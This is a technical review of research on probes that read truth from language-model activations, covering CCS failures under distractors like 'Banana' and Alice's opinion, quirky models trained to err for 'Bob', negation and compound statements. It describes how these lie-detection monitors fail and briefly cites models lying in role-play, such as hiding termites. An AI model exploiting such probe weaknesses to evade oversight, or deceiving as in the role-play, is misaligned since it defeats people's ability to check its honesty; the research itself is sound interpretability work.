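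Neither theorem shows that such a probe can be linear or that training will find it. A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training questions. But to label new questions in the same way, it needs a feature that the activations contain. Which feature it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser. When CCS does find truth, it must be because truth is salient in the activations, since other features would give an equally low loss.

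### Random words at the end of a review

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters; T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. The questions came from film reviews (IMDb), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and topic classification (DBpedia). Besides CCS, Farquhar and colleagues tried principal component analysis and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They trained each method from 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept the run with the lowest loss.

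The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, so a text might end "the sentiment of this example is positive. Banana". All three methods classified Chinchilla's activations accurately on the unmodified reviews, but adding the random words reduced their accuracy to 50%. Principal component analysis and k-means now separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews. The results of CCS varied with its starting weights, and a substantial number of the 50 probes sorted the reviews by the random word with 100% accuracy.

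The effect was weaker on DBpedia, where the right topic was more salient in Chinchilla's activations than the random word. Principal component analysis and k-means therefore still found the topic, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. The effect was also weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL than in the other models, although some CCS probes still picked up the word.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on six smaller models with different random words. On Mistral-7B, CCS classified 53% of the held-out reviews correctly and principal component analysis 51%. A supervised probe reached 94% on the same reviews, so the activations still contained the sentiment information that the unsupervised methods had missed.

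### How a linear probe can pick up the word

The "Banana" result appears to conflict with the probe's consistency term. The word ends both texts in a pair, so a probe that detected it would give both texts the same score, which the term penalises. When Marks raised this objection in an online discussion, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, replied that the probe learns a combination of the random word and the answer word. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) follows up that discussion.

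| End of the text | Probe for "Banana" | Probe for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The plain "Banana" probe has a loss of 1 on every pair. Its two probabilities are always equal, so it gives every question a 0.5, which favours neither answer. The combined probe has a loss of 0 and answers "positive" for every "Banana" review and "negative" for every "Shed" review, as in the first theorem. This kind of combination is called an exclusive or (XOR).

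Marks doubted that a linear probe could detect the combination. Normalisation is supposed to remove the answer word, and on a plot of the answer word against the random word, the two texts that should score 1 are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. Shah replied that the model also has a direction for the combination itself. In a simple example, each activation would have three numbers: one for the answer word (1 for "positive", −1 for "negative"), one for the random word (1 for "Banana", −1 for "Shed") and one for the product of the two.

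| End of the text | Activation | After subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

Normalisation removes the first number. The second is the same for both texts in a pair, so it cancels when the probe compares them. Only the third remains, and it differs by 2 for "Banana" reviews and by −2 for "Shed" reviews, so a linear probe can easily detect it.

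More normalisation would not obviously help, because truth is also a combination of a feature of the question and the answer. For example, "The sentiment of this example is positive" is true when the review's sentiment matches the answer word. As Shah pointed out, normalisation that removed every such combination would also remove what CCS is meant to find.

Marks thought it very unlikely that a model would have directions for such useless combinations, so he looked for them in Llama-2-13B. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" and trained linear probes, which detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. Probes also detected the same kind of combination when random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe for "Alice" and "not"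 did no better than the 75% a linear probe can reach without a separate direction for the combination. He concluded that Shah had been right.

This shows that a linear probe can express at least some of these irrelevant features, which closes one of the gaps left by the theorem. It also raises a problem for supervised probes. Suppose someone trains a probe only on statements about films, and the model also represents a second feature that matches truth for films but is its opposite for every other subject. If the two features have directions of equal size, training gives them equal weight. On a statement about physics, they have opposite signs and cancel out, so the probe performs at chance.

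Probes usually transfer much better than that. Shah's explanation is that basic features are more salient than combinations, either because the model uses them more or because many of the combinations arise by accident. Suppose the direction for truth is twice as large as the one for its combination with topic. A probe that weights them 2 and 1 gives a true statement about films a score of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and a true statement about physics a score of 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, so it still gets the physics statement right. Marks's data fit this explanation. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, but their combination appeared only from about the sixth.

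CCS has less protection against finding the character's opinion instead of the truth. Its normalisation removes the answer word, and comparing the two texts cancels whatever they share, which leaves only features that depend on the question and answer together. CCS finds truth only if truth is the most salient of these. Shah therefore prefers to use contrast pairs with labels, and sees no good reason to expect unsupervised methods to work better.

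### Alice's stated and implied opinions

Real questions often come with somebody's opinion, which makes Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment more realistic than the one with "Banana". They introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added that everyone agrees with her and always copies her answers. After each review, the prompt gave her opinion, positive or negative at random, and ended with "What do you think? I think it is" followed by the answer word.

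On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time CCS did so consistently across seeds, and probes at other layers had the same problem. One mention of Alice's opinion was also enough to cause this on T5-11B. For T5-FLAN-XXL, the team had to repeat the opinion five times, and the CCS probes still varied.

Laurito and colleagues found a smaller effect than in the original experiment. On Mistral-7B, CCS was only 56% accurate, but just a few of the probes tracked Alice's opinion, so most of the others were simply poor. Principal component analysis reached 68% accuracy. On the other models, Alice's opinion often interfered with the probes.

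Farquhar and colleagues note that these results fit two explanations equally well. The probes may have found Alice's beliefs, or they may only detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match, as in "Alice thinks it is positive" followed by "I think it is positive".

The label is also questionable, because the prompt's last sentence is about what the speaker thinks, and everyone copies Alice, according to the prompt. If that includes the speaker, "I think it is positive" is true whenever Alice says "positive", even if the reviewer hated the film. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion might then classify that sentence correctly even when it gets the review's sentiment wrong.

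In the third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. It showed her choosing between two topics for each of three short texts, then gave a fourth text for her to classify. In one version she always chose correctly. In the other, she gave a wrong answer whenever the text was about a company, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the texts that weren't about companies, so a probe that tracked Alice's opinion would score near 0% on the company texts and well on the rest.

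On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes did this, while principal component analysis and k-means still found the correct topic. The effect did not appear on the T5 models. On T5-11B, the CCS probes seemed mainly to detect whether a text was about a company, regardless of how Alice behaved. On T5-FLAN-XXL, they were accurate in both versions.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on any of three smaller models either. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes identified the topic accurately and none came close to 0% on companies. They suspect that Alice's habit is less salient in a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size. But the habit did strongly affect what the small models wrote:

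| Accuracy of the model's own answers on company texts | Alice always right | Alice wrong about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

So Mistral-7B usually gave a wrong answer while CCS recovered the right one from its activations. Burns and colleagues designed CCS to do this, and the result is better for CCS than Laurito and colleagues suggest. Whether the model's answer is wrong, though, depends on how one reads the prompt, which ends with "Alice says". If the model is predicting Alice's words, and she would avoid saying "company", its answer is correct.

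### Small changes to the prompt

In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without adding a competing feature. One prompt was plain, one described a Professor Smith who had instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and one kept the instructions but left out the professor. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially principal component analysis and k-means, were more accurate with either of the longer prompts than with the plain one. The differences were less systematic for the T5 models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

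Laurito and colleagues thought TruthfulQA had too many ambiguous questions to support a conclusion, and their results on it varied too much to interpret. They ran the same comparison on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims, many of which involve misconceptions. The table gives the accuracies for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Plain prompt | Instructions only | Instructions and professor |
|---|---|---|---|
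| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Principal component analysis | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

The supervised probe does equally well with all three prompts, so the activations seem to contain about the same amount of information about truth each time. The instructions change how salient that information is. A researcher without labels could not tell that the plain prompt was the worst of the three.

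Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often CCS and principal component analysis gave the same answer. Two independent methods with accuracies a and b would agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, or 68% if both were 80% accurate. CCS and principal component analysis agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case. Some of the excess agreement could come from questions that are hard for any method, but the excess also fits the earlier finding that the logical terms in the CCS loss add little.

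### Removing the distraction by clustering

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove features like "Banana" before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, has four steps:

- Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
- Sort the pairs into clusters of similar averages.
- Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" texts from each "positive" text and the mean of the "negative" texts from each "negative" text, and divide each group by its spread.
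- Train CCS or another unsupervised probe on the result.

Averaging over each pair keeps truth from affecting the clusters. One text in each pair is true and the other false, so a number that is 1 for true and −1 for false averages to zero. The answer word cancels out in the same way. The random word is the same in both texts, so averaging preserves it, and the pairs form a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster.

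In the three-number example, every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster is at (1, 1, 1). Subtracting their mean sets all three numbers to zero, which removes the combination that CCS had found instead of truth. A fourth number representing truth would still vary, because only about half of these texts are true.

The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds the number of clusters by itself, so the researcher doesn't need to know in advance what the distracting features are. Laurito and colleagues clustered only the training data and normalised the test data in the ordinary way, so the probe was tested on unclustered activations. The accuracies on Mistral-7B were as follows.

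| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with clustering | 77% | 77% |
| Principal component analysis | 51% | 68% |
| Principal component analysis with clustering | 81% | 69% |
| Supervised probe | 94% | 85% |

Clustering restored much of the accuracy lost to random words. It also made CCS much more resistant to Alice's opinion, but hardly changed the results of principal component analysis in that experiment. Phi-2 was an exception, as its probes became less accurate after clustering in the Alice experiment. On the three CommonClaim prompts, clustering made almost no difference. CCS scored 65%, 74% and 76% with it, and 66%, 73% and 76% without.

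The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It could fail on film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review, so its sentiment remains in the average just as "Banana" does. If the algorithm put the positive reviews in one cluster and the negative ones in another, every "positive" text in a cluster would have the same truth value, and subtracting the mean would remove the information about truth. The accuracies of 77% and 81% imply that this did not happen on a large scale here, but it might happen on data where the answer is the most salient thing about the question.

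Cluster normalisation also can't distinguish what a model knows from what a character in the prompt believes, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every prompt introduces a man who thinks the Earth is flat, and the model has a direction for "true according to this man". For the question "Is the Earth flat?", that direction gives the "Yes" text a high value and the "No" text a low one. It changes sign within each pair, as truth does, so it averages to zero and the clustering algorithm can't detect it. After normalisation, CCS can still find either this direction or the one for truth. Alice's stated opinion was easier to remove because the sentence reporting it was the same in both texts and varied between reviews.

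Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have many such directions, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. A character's beliefs can also be perfectly consistent, so stricter logical tests would not necessarily rule them out. The existence of these directions remains a conjecture, and the experiments with Alice do not establish that her beliefs have their own direction, because matching words could explain the clearest result.

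### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) obtained more favourable results by training the character's errors into the model. They made 12 datasets and finetuned eight base models on each, producing 96 "quirky" models. The base models were six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of error when it contained "Bob".

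Bob's errors follow a rule, and each rule is meant to be a fairly plausible mistake:

| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the result equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Does the first sentence imply the second or contradict it? | Decide by whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is greater than zero |
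| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's most populous city |

Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty. For sums it is the size of the smaller number, and for cities it is how small the population is. The easiest quarter of questions count as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The model answers Alice's prompts correctly, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either the truth or the model's output. When the team scored probes only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 meant that the probe tracked the correct answer, and 0 meant that it tracked Bob's.

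At the middle layers, the probes mostly kept giving the correct answer. At later layers they became less predictable and sometimes followed the model's output, so the choice of layer matters. The team chose the layer without looking at Bob's prompts. They took the earliest layer at which a probe's AUROC, on data like its training data, was at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, the threshold would be 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88.

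The hardest test was to train on Alice's easy questions and apply the probe to Bob's hard ones. This imitates the situation in which people can only check simple answers but want to know whether a model is right about difficult ones. To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a supervised probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts, which was 0.87 on hard questions. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers but scored against the correct ones, which was 0.53 on Bob's hard questions. A share of 100% would mean that the probe predicts the correct answers as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's.

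A supervised probe on contrast pairs worked best. It recovered 89% of the gap when only the character changed. When the questions also became harder, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. The table shows results for this harder test.

| Method | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe, contrast pairs | Alice's, easy | 75% |
| Supervised probe, single texts | Alice's, easy | 68% |
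| CCS | Alice's, easy | 54% |
| Principal component analysis | Alice's, easy | 54% |
| Principal component analysis | All | 36% |
| CCS | All | 15% |

A share of 54% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and 15% to about 0.58. These are averages, and results varied widely between datasets. CCS recovered 93% of the gap on the sentiment of reviews but only 35% on whether one sentence implies another. The share means little on some datasets because the floor and ceiling are so close. For capitals, they are 0.89 and 0.93, so small changes in AUROC produce very large positive or negative shares. Mallen and colleagues therefore calculated the overall share from the averaged AUROCs.

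The finetuned models still encoded the correct answers that probes trained on Alice's easy questions missed when transferred to Bob's prompts. A supervised probe trained directly on Bob's prompts, with the correct answers as labels, had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts.

The one advantage of CCS and principal component analysis was that they rarely switched to Bob's answers. If they worked well on Alice's easy questions, they usually worked well on Bob's hard ones, whereas a supervised probe that read a late layer could do well on Alice's and fail badly on Bob's. However, the two unsupervised methods often didn't work very well even on Alice's questions, and they also needed labels to choose the sign.

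CCS was also sensitive to wording. In most experiments, all the questions in a dataset had the same format. When Mallen and colleagues randomly gave each question one of at least ten formats, the share that CCS recovered on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to −1%, while the supervised probe on contrast pairs went from 87% to 83%. Ending every question with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52%. This failure fits the DeepMind results well, because differences in format are irrelevant features that vary from question to question, much like "Banana" and "Shed".

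### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that existing unsupervised methods are not good enough to discover what a model knows. Mallen and colleagues concluded that simple probes can be fairly reliable guides to the truth when a model's output is wrong. These conclusions are mostly compatible, because Mallen's relies mainly on supervised probes, which also worked well in Farquhar's experiments. The studies seem to conflict only over CCS, which did not track the sentiment of the reviews in Farquhar's study but recovered about half of the gap in Mallen's.

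Most of this difference probably comes from the training data. Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS on prompts in which the competing feature varied at random from question to question. Mallen and colleagues usually trained it on easy questions answered by Alice, who is always correct, so nothing comparable competed with the truth. Bob appeared only in the test. When they included both characters in the training data, as Farquhar and colleagues had in effect done with their two random words, the share that CCS recovered fell from 54% to 15%. The larger training set also contained harder questions, so the results don't show how much of the drop was due to Bob.

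This result undermines the main argument for CCS, which is that it can learn from questions nobody can label. If CCS works best on easy questions where the model is known to be truthful, then it works best on questions people can label, and a supervised probe does better on those.

Another difference is that a quirky model has been finetuned on correct answers to the kind of question in the test, which may well make truth more salient in its activations. Chinchilla had no such finetuning before it judged the reviews. Bob's opinion also never appears in the prompt, so the model has to work it out from a rule, whereas Alice's opinion in the DeepMind experiment was written just before the answer, and the probe only needed to compare two words.

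It is also unclear whether the probes on the quirky models found the truth or Alice's opinion, because Alice is always right in these datasets. A model trained to imitate both characters might compute Alice's answer even when the prompt names Bob, and a probe for her answer would get the same AUROC as a probe for the truth. Distinguishing the two would require questions that Alice gets wrong.

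## Negated and compound statements

Many real questions contain "not". Adding the word to a statement reverses its truth value but leaves its subject and most of its wording unchanged, so negation is a simple test of whether a probe tracks truth. The test also requires no extra knowledge, since a model that has learned that the earth orbits the sun has all the facts it needs to judge "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

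### Probes that fail on "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell built one of the first supervised truth probes, a small neural network with three hidden layers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt it for LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 60 layers. They trained probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, nearly all affirmative. When tested on a topic left out of training, the probes were right 69% to 97% of the time. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

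| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

A probe that labelled every negated statement false would score 50%. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would classify a negation correctly only when it misclassified the original statement, which happens about 18% of the time for scientific facts. The actual accuracy of 37% to 41% lies between these two scores.

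The extra training helped less than one might expect, even though it included the affirmative version of every test statement and negated statements about the other topic (550 in the case of companies). The affirmative versions may even have done harm, because a flexible network can memorise that sentences about the earth orbiting the sun are true and then label the negation true as well.

CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on contrast pairs made from each statement and its negation. The loss fell as low as 0.003, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible accuracy. The last-layer probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it was detecting the word "not".

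Normalisation should have prevented this because it sets the average activation of both groups to zero. A linear probe's average score before the sigmoid is then the constant b for both. But these CCS probes had a hidden layer, which lets a probe use other differences between the groups, such as the shapes of their distributions. In a note added to the journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) accepted that linear probes could not separate the two groups. The linear probes still reached a low loss by finding directions unrelated to truth, and their accuracies were 53% to 56%.

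Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that neither supervised probes nor CCS measures what a model believes. A supervised probe may learn a property that nearly matches truth, such as "true and contains no negation". They argued that CCS's requirement of logical consistency is too weak, because properties other than truth also meet it. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always one.

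That argument is slightly hasty. The second property is not the first one applied to the negated statement. For a true but little-known fact, a probe for "true and commonly believed" would reject both the statement and its negation, which the CCS loss penalises. However, a probe for "most people believe this" would pass wherever most people hold a view. Farquhar and colleagues later proved the general point.

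Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. Reversing the uncle's advice gives excellent forecasts, but the uncle doesn't believe them, because he invests according to his own advice. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs, and consider it largely an empirical question.

### Training on statements and their opposites

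One cause of the failure is that true affirmative statements also tend to be likely text, so a probe can easily confuse the two. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured this with simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers. For statements about where cities are, the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For Spanish translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. Negation can reverse the correlation because the likely word often makes the sentence false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

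A probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", can succeed by detecting that "Paris" and "France" belong together. Adding negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", to the training set makes this feature useless, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the statements, while truth still matches the correct label for all of them.

Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both statements and their opposites transferred better. For statements about cities, most of the gain was on negated Spanish translations. But adding "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" also helped, even though the other test sets had nothing to do with numbers. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained on both comparisons classified more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish translations correctly. Adding negations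 seems to have a small drawback, as it often made transfer to other affirmative statements slightly worse on the 13-billion version.

They also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on affirmative Spanish translations but worse than chance on some sets where the true statements were less likely than the false ones. A probe that does well on both kinds of set must be using something besides likelihood.

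Their preferred probe takes the truth direction to be the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones. The usual method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights to separate the training examples as well as possible, which can give a different direction. Suppose truth moves an activation by (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds a random multiple of (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) separates true from false statements perfectly because the unrelated feature cancels out. The difference in means is (2, 0), which separates them less cleanly but is the direction in which truth moves the activation.

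The distinction matters when a researcher wants to change the model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2 to label Spanish translations as true or false, and shifted its activations along each probe's direction as it read them. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse. The scores below are for the 13-billion-parameter version.

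| Training statements | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

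The truth probes had very similar accuracies on these translations, so accuracy alone would not have shown which direction most influenced the output. The last row casts some doubt on the claim that this influence comes from truth, because a direction for likely text also worked fairly well. Likelihood and truth almost coincide on affirmative translations, so the experiment cannot fully separate them.

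### Two directions

Marks and Tegmark left open whether affirmative and negated statements share a truth direction or have one each. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that activations contain two directions that matter for truth. They approximated the activation of each statement as

activation = m + t · G + t · a · P.

Here m is the average activation for the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is the general truth direction, and P is a direction whose sign flips when a statement is negated. The product t · a is 1 when the statement is true with any "not" removed, so a probe along P classifies a statement and its negation the same way.

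For example, in two dimensions with m = (0, 0), G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2), a difference-in-means probe fitted only to the affirmative statements has the direction (1, 2). A probe fitted to all four statements has the direction (1, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Affirmative-only probe | Probe fitted to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
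| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe classifies its training statements correctly but gets both negations wrong. The second probe classifies all of these statements correctly, because P cancels out when the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

How well the first probe works on negated statements depends on the relative lengths of G and P. If they are perpendicular, its score for a true negation is the squared length of G minus the squared length of P, here 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies negations backwards. If P were (0, 1), the score would be 0 and the probe would be at chance. If P were (0, 0.5), the score would be 0.75 and the probe would be right.

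Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using six topics. G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On held-out topics, P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models, but Poulis and colleagues later found that this pattern holds only at some layers.

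The formula is also incomplete. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations for cities, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones. This probe did not work on other topics, so it must have used features that correlate with truth only in statements about cities. This is a reason to train probes on many topics as well as on both polarities.

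Bürger and colleagues used the two-direction account to build a new classifier. It measures a statement along G and along another direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, then fits an ordinary probe to these two numbers, so the threshold can vary with polarity. They compared it with other methods on topics absent from the training data and on lies the model told in role-play, for example as an estate agent selling a house with termites.

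| Method | Unseen topics | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

The role-play column covers only clear cases. Bürger sorted 208 replies by hand and judged 104 to be unambiguously truthful or unambiguously lies. The rest included 18 ambiguous lies, such as an agent admitting to "a minor issue with termites about a year ago" when the house still has them. The new classifier was right about these 59% of the time and logistic regression 68%. The new classifier therefore lost its advantage on ambiguous lies, though 18 replies are too few to rank the two.

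Most of the new classifier's errors on the clear cases came from its threshold, which was learned from simple statements and was slightly off. The lies and the truthful replies separated almost perfectly along G, with an AUROC of about 1. The threshold also caused the errors on cities, where nearly all of the roughly 200 errors were false statements that the classifier labelled as true.

### Differences between models

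Levinstein and Herrmann attributed the failure on negations to the probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the language model matters more. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
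|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

An AUROC of 0.51 would pass this test, so the table does not show that the probes were accurate. Success means roughly that direction G outweighs direction P. The trend is still clear, and the choice of probe made almost no difference for the more capable models. Bao and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights to check that the probes had not created the truth direction themselves. The AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

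Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar effect of model size. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, while in the 70-billion version they separated along the same direction. In the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations also changed with depth, from opposite in the early layers to perpendicular and finally aligned in later ones.

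This makes it hard to say why the original probes failed. Bao and colleagues did not test LLaMA 30B, and they read activations from layers before the middle of each model, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann used only layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60. A weaker model, a worse choice of layer or an overly flexible probe could each explain the failure. The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024. If the trend has continued, negation should be less of a problem in current models.

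### "And" and "or"

A model judging a compound statement such as "Oxygen is necessary for humans to breathe and the sun revolves around the moon" has to evaluate two claims and combine the results. Probes trained on single statements generalise fairly well to compound ones. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated statements from all six topics, and these transferred to conjunctions and disjunctions on Llama-3.1-8B. Disjunctions were harder for animals, chemical elements and Spanish words.

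Bürger and colleagues found that adding negations to the training data improved the separation of true and false compound statements, while adding compound statements as well brought little further benefit. Two directions were still enough to describe most of the variation related to truth when the data included conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations.

CCS performed worse in an experiment on Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Each test item joined two candidate answers to a TruthfulQA question with "and" or "or", and the task was to judge whether the combination was correct. The table compares CCS probes trained on single answers, CCS probes trained on the type of answer being tested, untrained random probes and supervised probes.

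| Model and test answers | CCS, single answers | CCS, same type | Random | Supervised, same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, single | 76% | 76% | 60% | 98% |
| Llama 2, "and" | 75% | 62% | 58% | 97% |
| Llama 2, "or" | 64% | 62% | 56% | 97% |
| Llama 3, single | 76% | 76% | 65% | 98% |
| Llama 3, "and" | 75% | 75% | 57% | 97% |
| Llama 3, "or" | 61% | 60% | 55% | 97% |

CCS probes trained on single answers performed almost as well on conjunctions as on single answers. In Llama 2, they did much better than probes trained directly on conjunctions, which again suggests that CCS works best when trained on simple questions. On disjunctions, all the CCS probes performed about as well as the random probes.

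The experimenter blamed the ambiguity of "or". If both answers are correct, "A or B" is true in the inclusive sense and false in the exclusive one. This may have hurt CCS's performance, but the supervised probes reached 97% on the same disjunctions, so the activations contained a feature that matched the labels.

The average accuracies also hide changes in which questions a probe gets right. For some questions, a CCS probe trained on single answers classified every example correctly. Probes trained on conjunctions did the same for an average of only 36% of these questions in Llama 2 and 78% in Llama 3, though the Llama 3 figure comes from just six runs. Two probes with similar accuracies may therefore be relying on quite different features.

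Laurito and colleagues' complaint about ambiguous questions in TruthfulQA applies here too. When a question asks which of one's beliefs people find controversial, the expected answer is "I have no comment". Joining that answer to another with "or" does not produce a checkable statement.

### Transfer to other kinds of question

Negation and conjunction change a statement's form but keep the same facts. A much broader comparison on Llama-2-13b-chat also changed the subject and the format. It built about 1,500 probes by combining eight ways of finding a direction, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on every dataset. The datasets included the film reviews and other tasks from Burns and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark's statements, and multiple-choice questions with a prompt about how plausible each answer was.

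The comparison measured a probe's accuracy on a new dataset as a percentage of the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of that accuracy on average. The best was a difference-in-means probe trained at layer 21 on DBpedia, where the task is to identify the topic of a short text. It recovered 93%, and probes with slightly different settings did nearly as well.

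These shares overstate how well the probes generalise because they are measured from zero accuracy rather than from chance. On a dataset where the best probe scores 62.5%, coin flips would recover 80% of that accuracy. For most datasets, the test also compared a true and a false answer to the same question, so a poorly placed threshold could not lower the score.

The datasets fell into three clusters, one for each research project that produced them, and probes transferred better within a cluster. This suggests that shared wording and format helped. Probes mostly transferred poorly from Marks and Tegmark's statements to other datasets, and from other datasets to theirs. However, their conjunctions about cities worked surprisingly well as training data, while their disjunctions did not.

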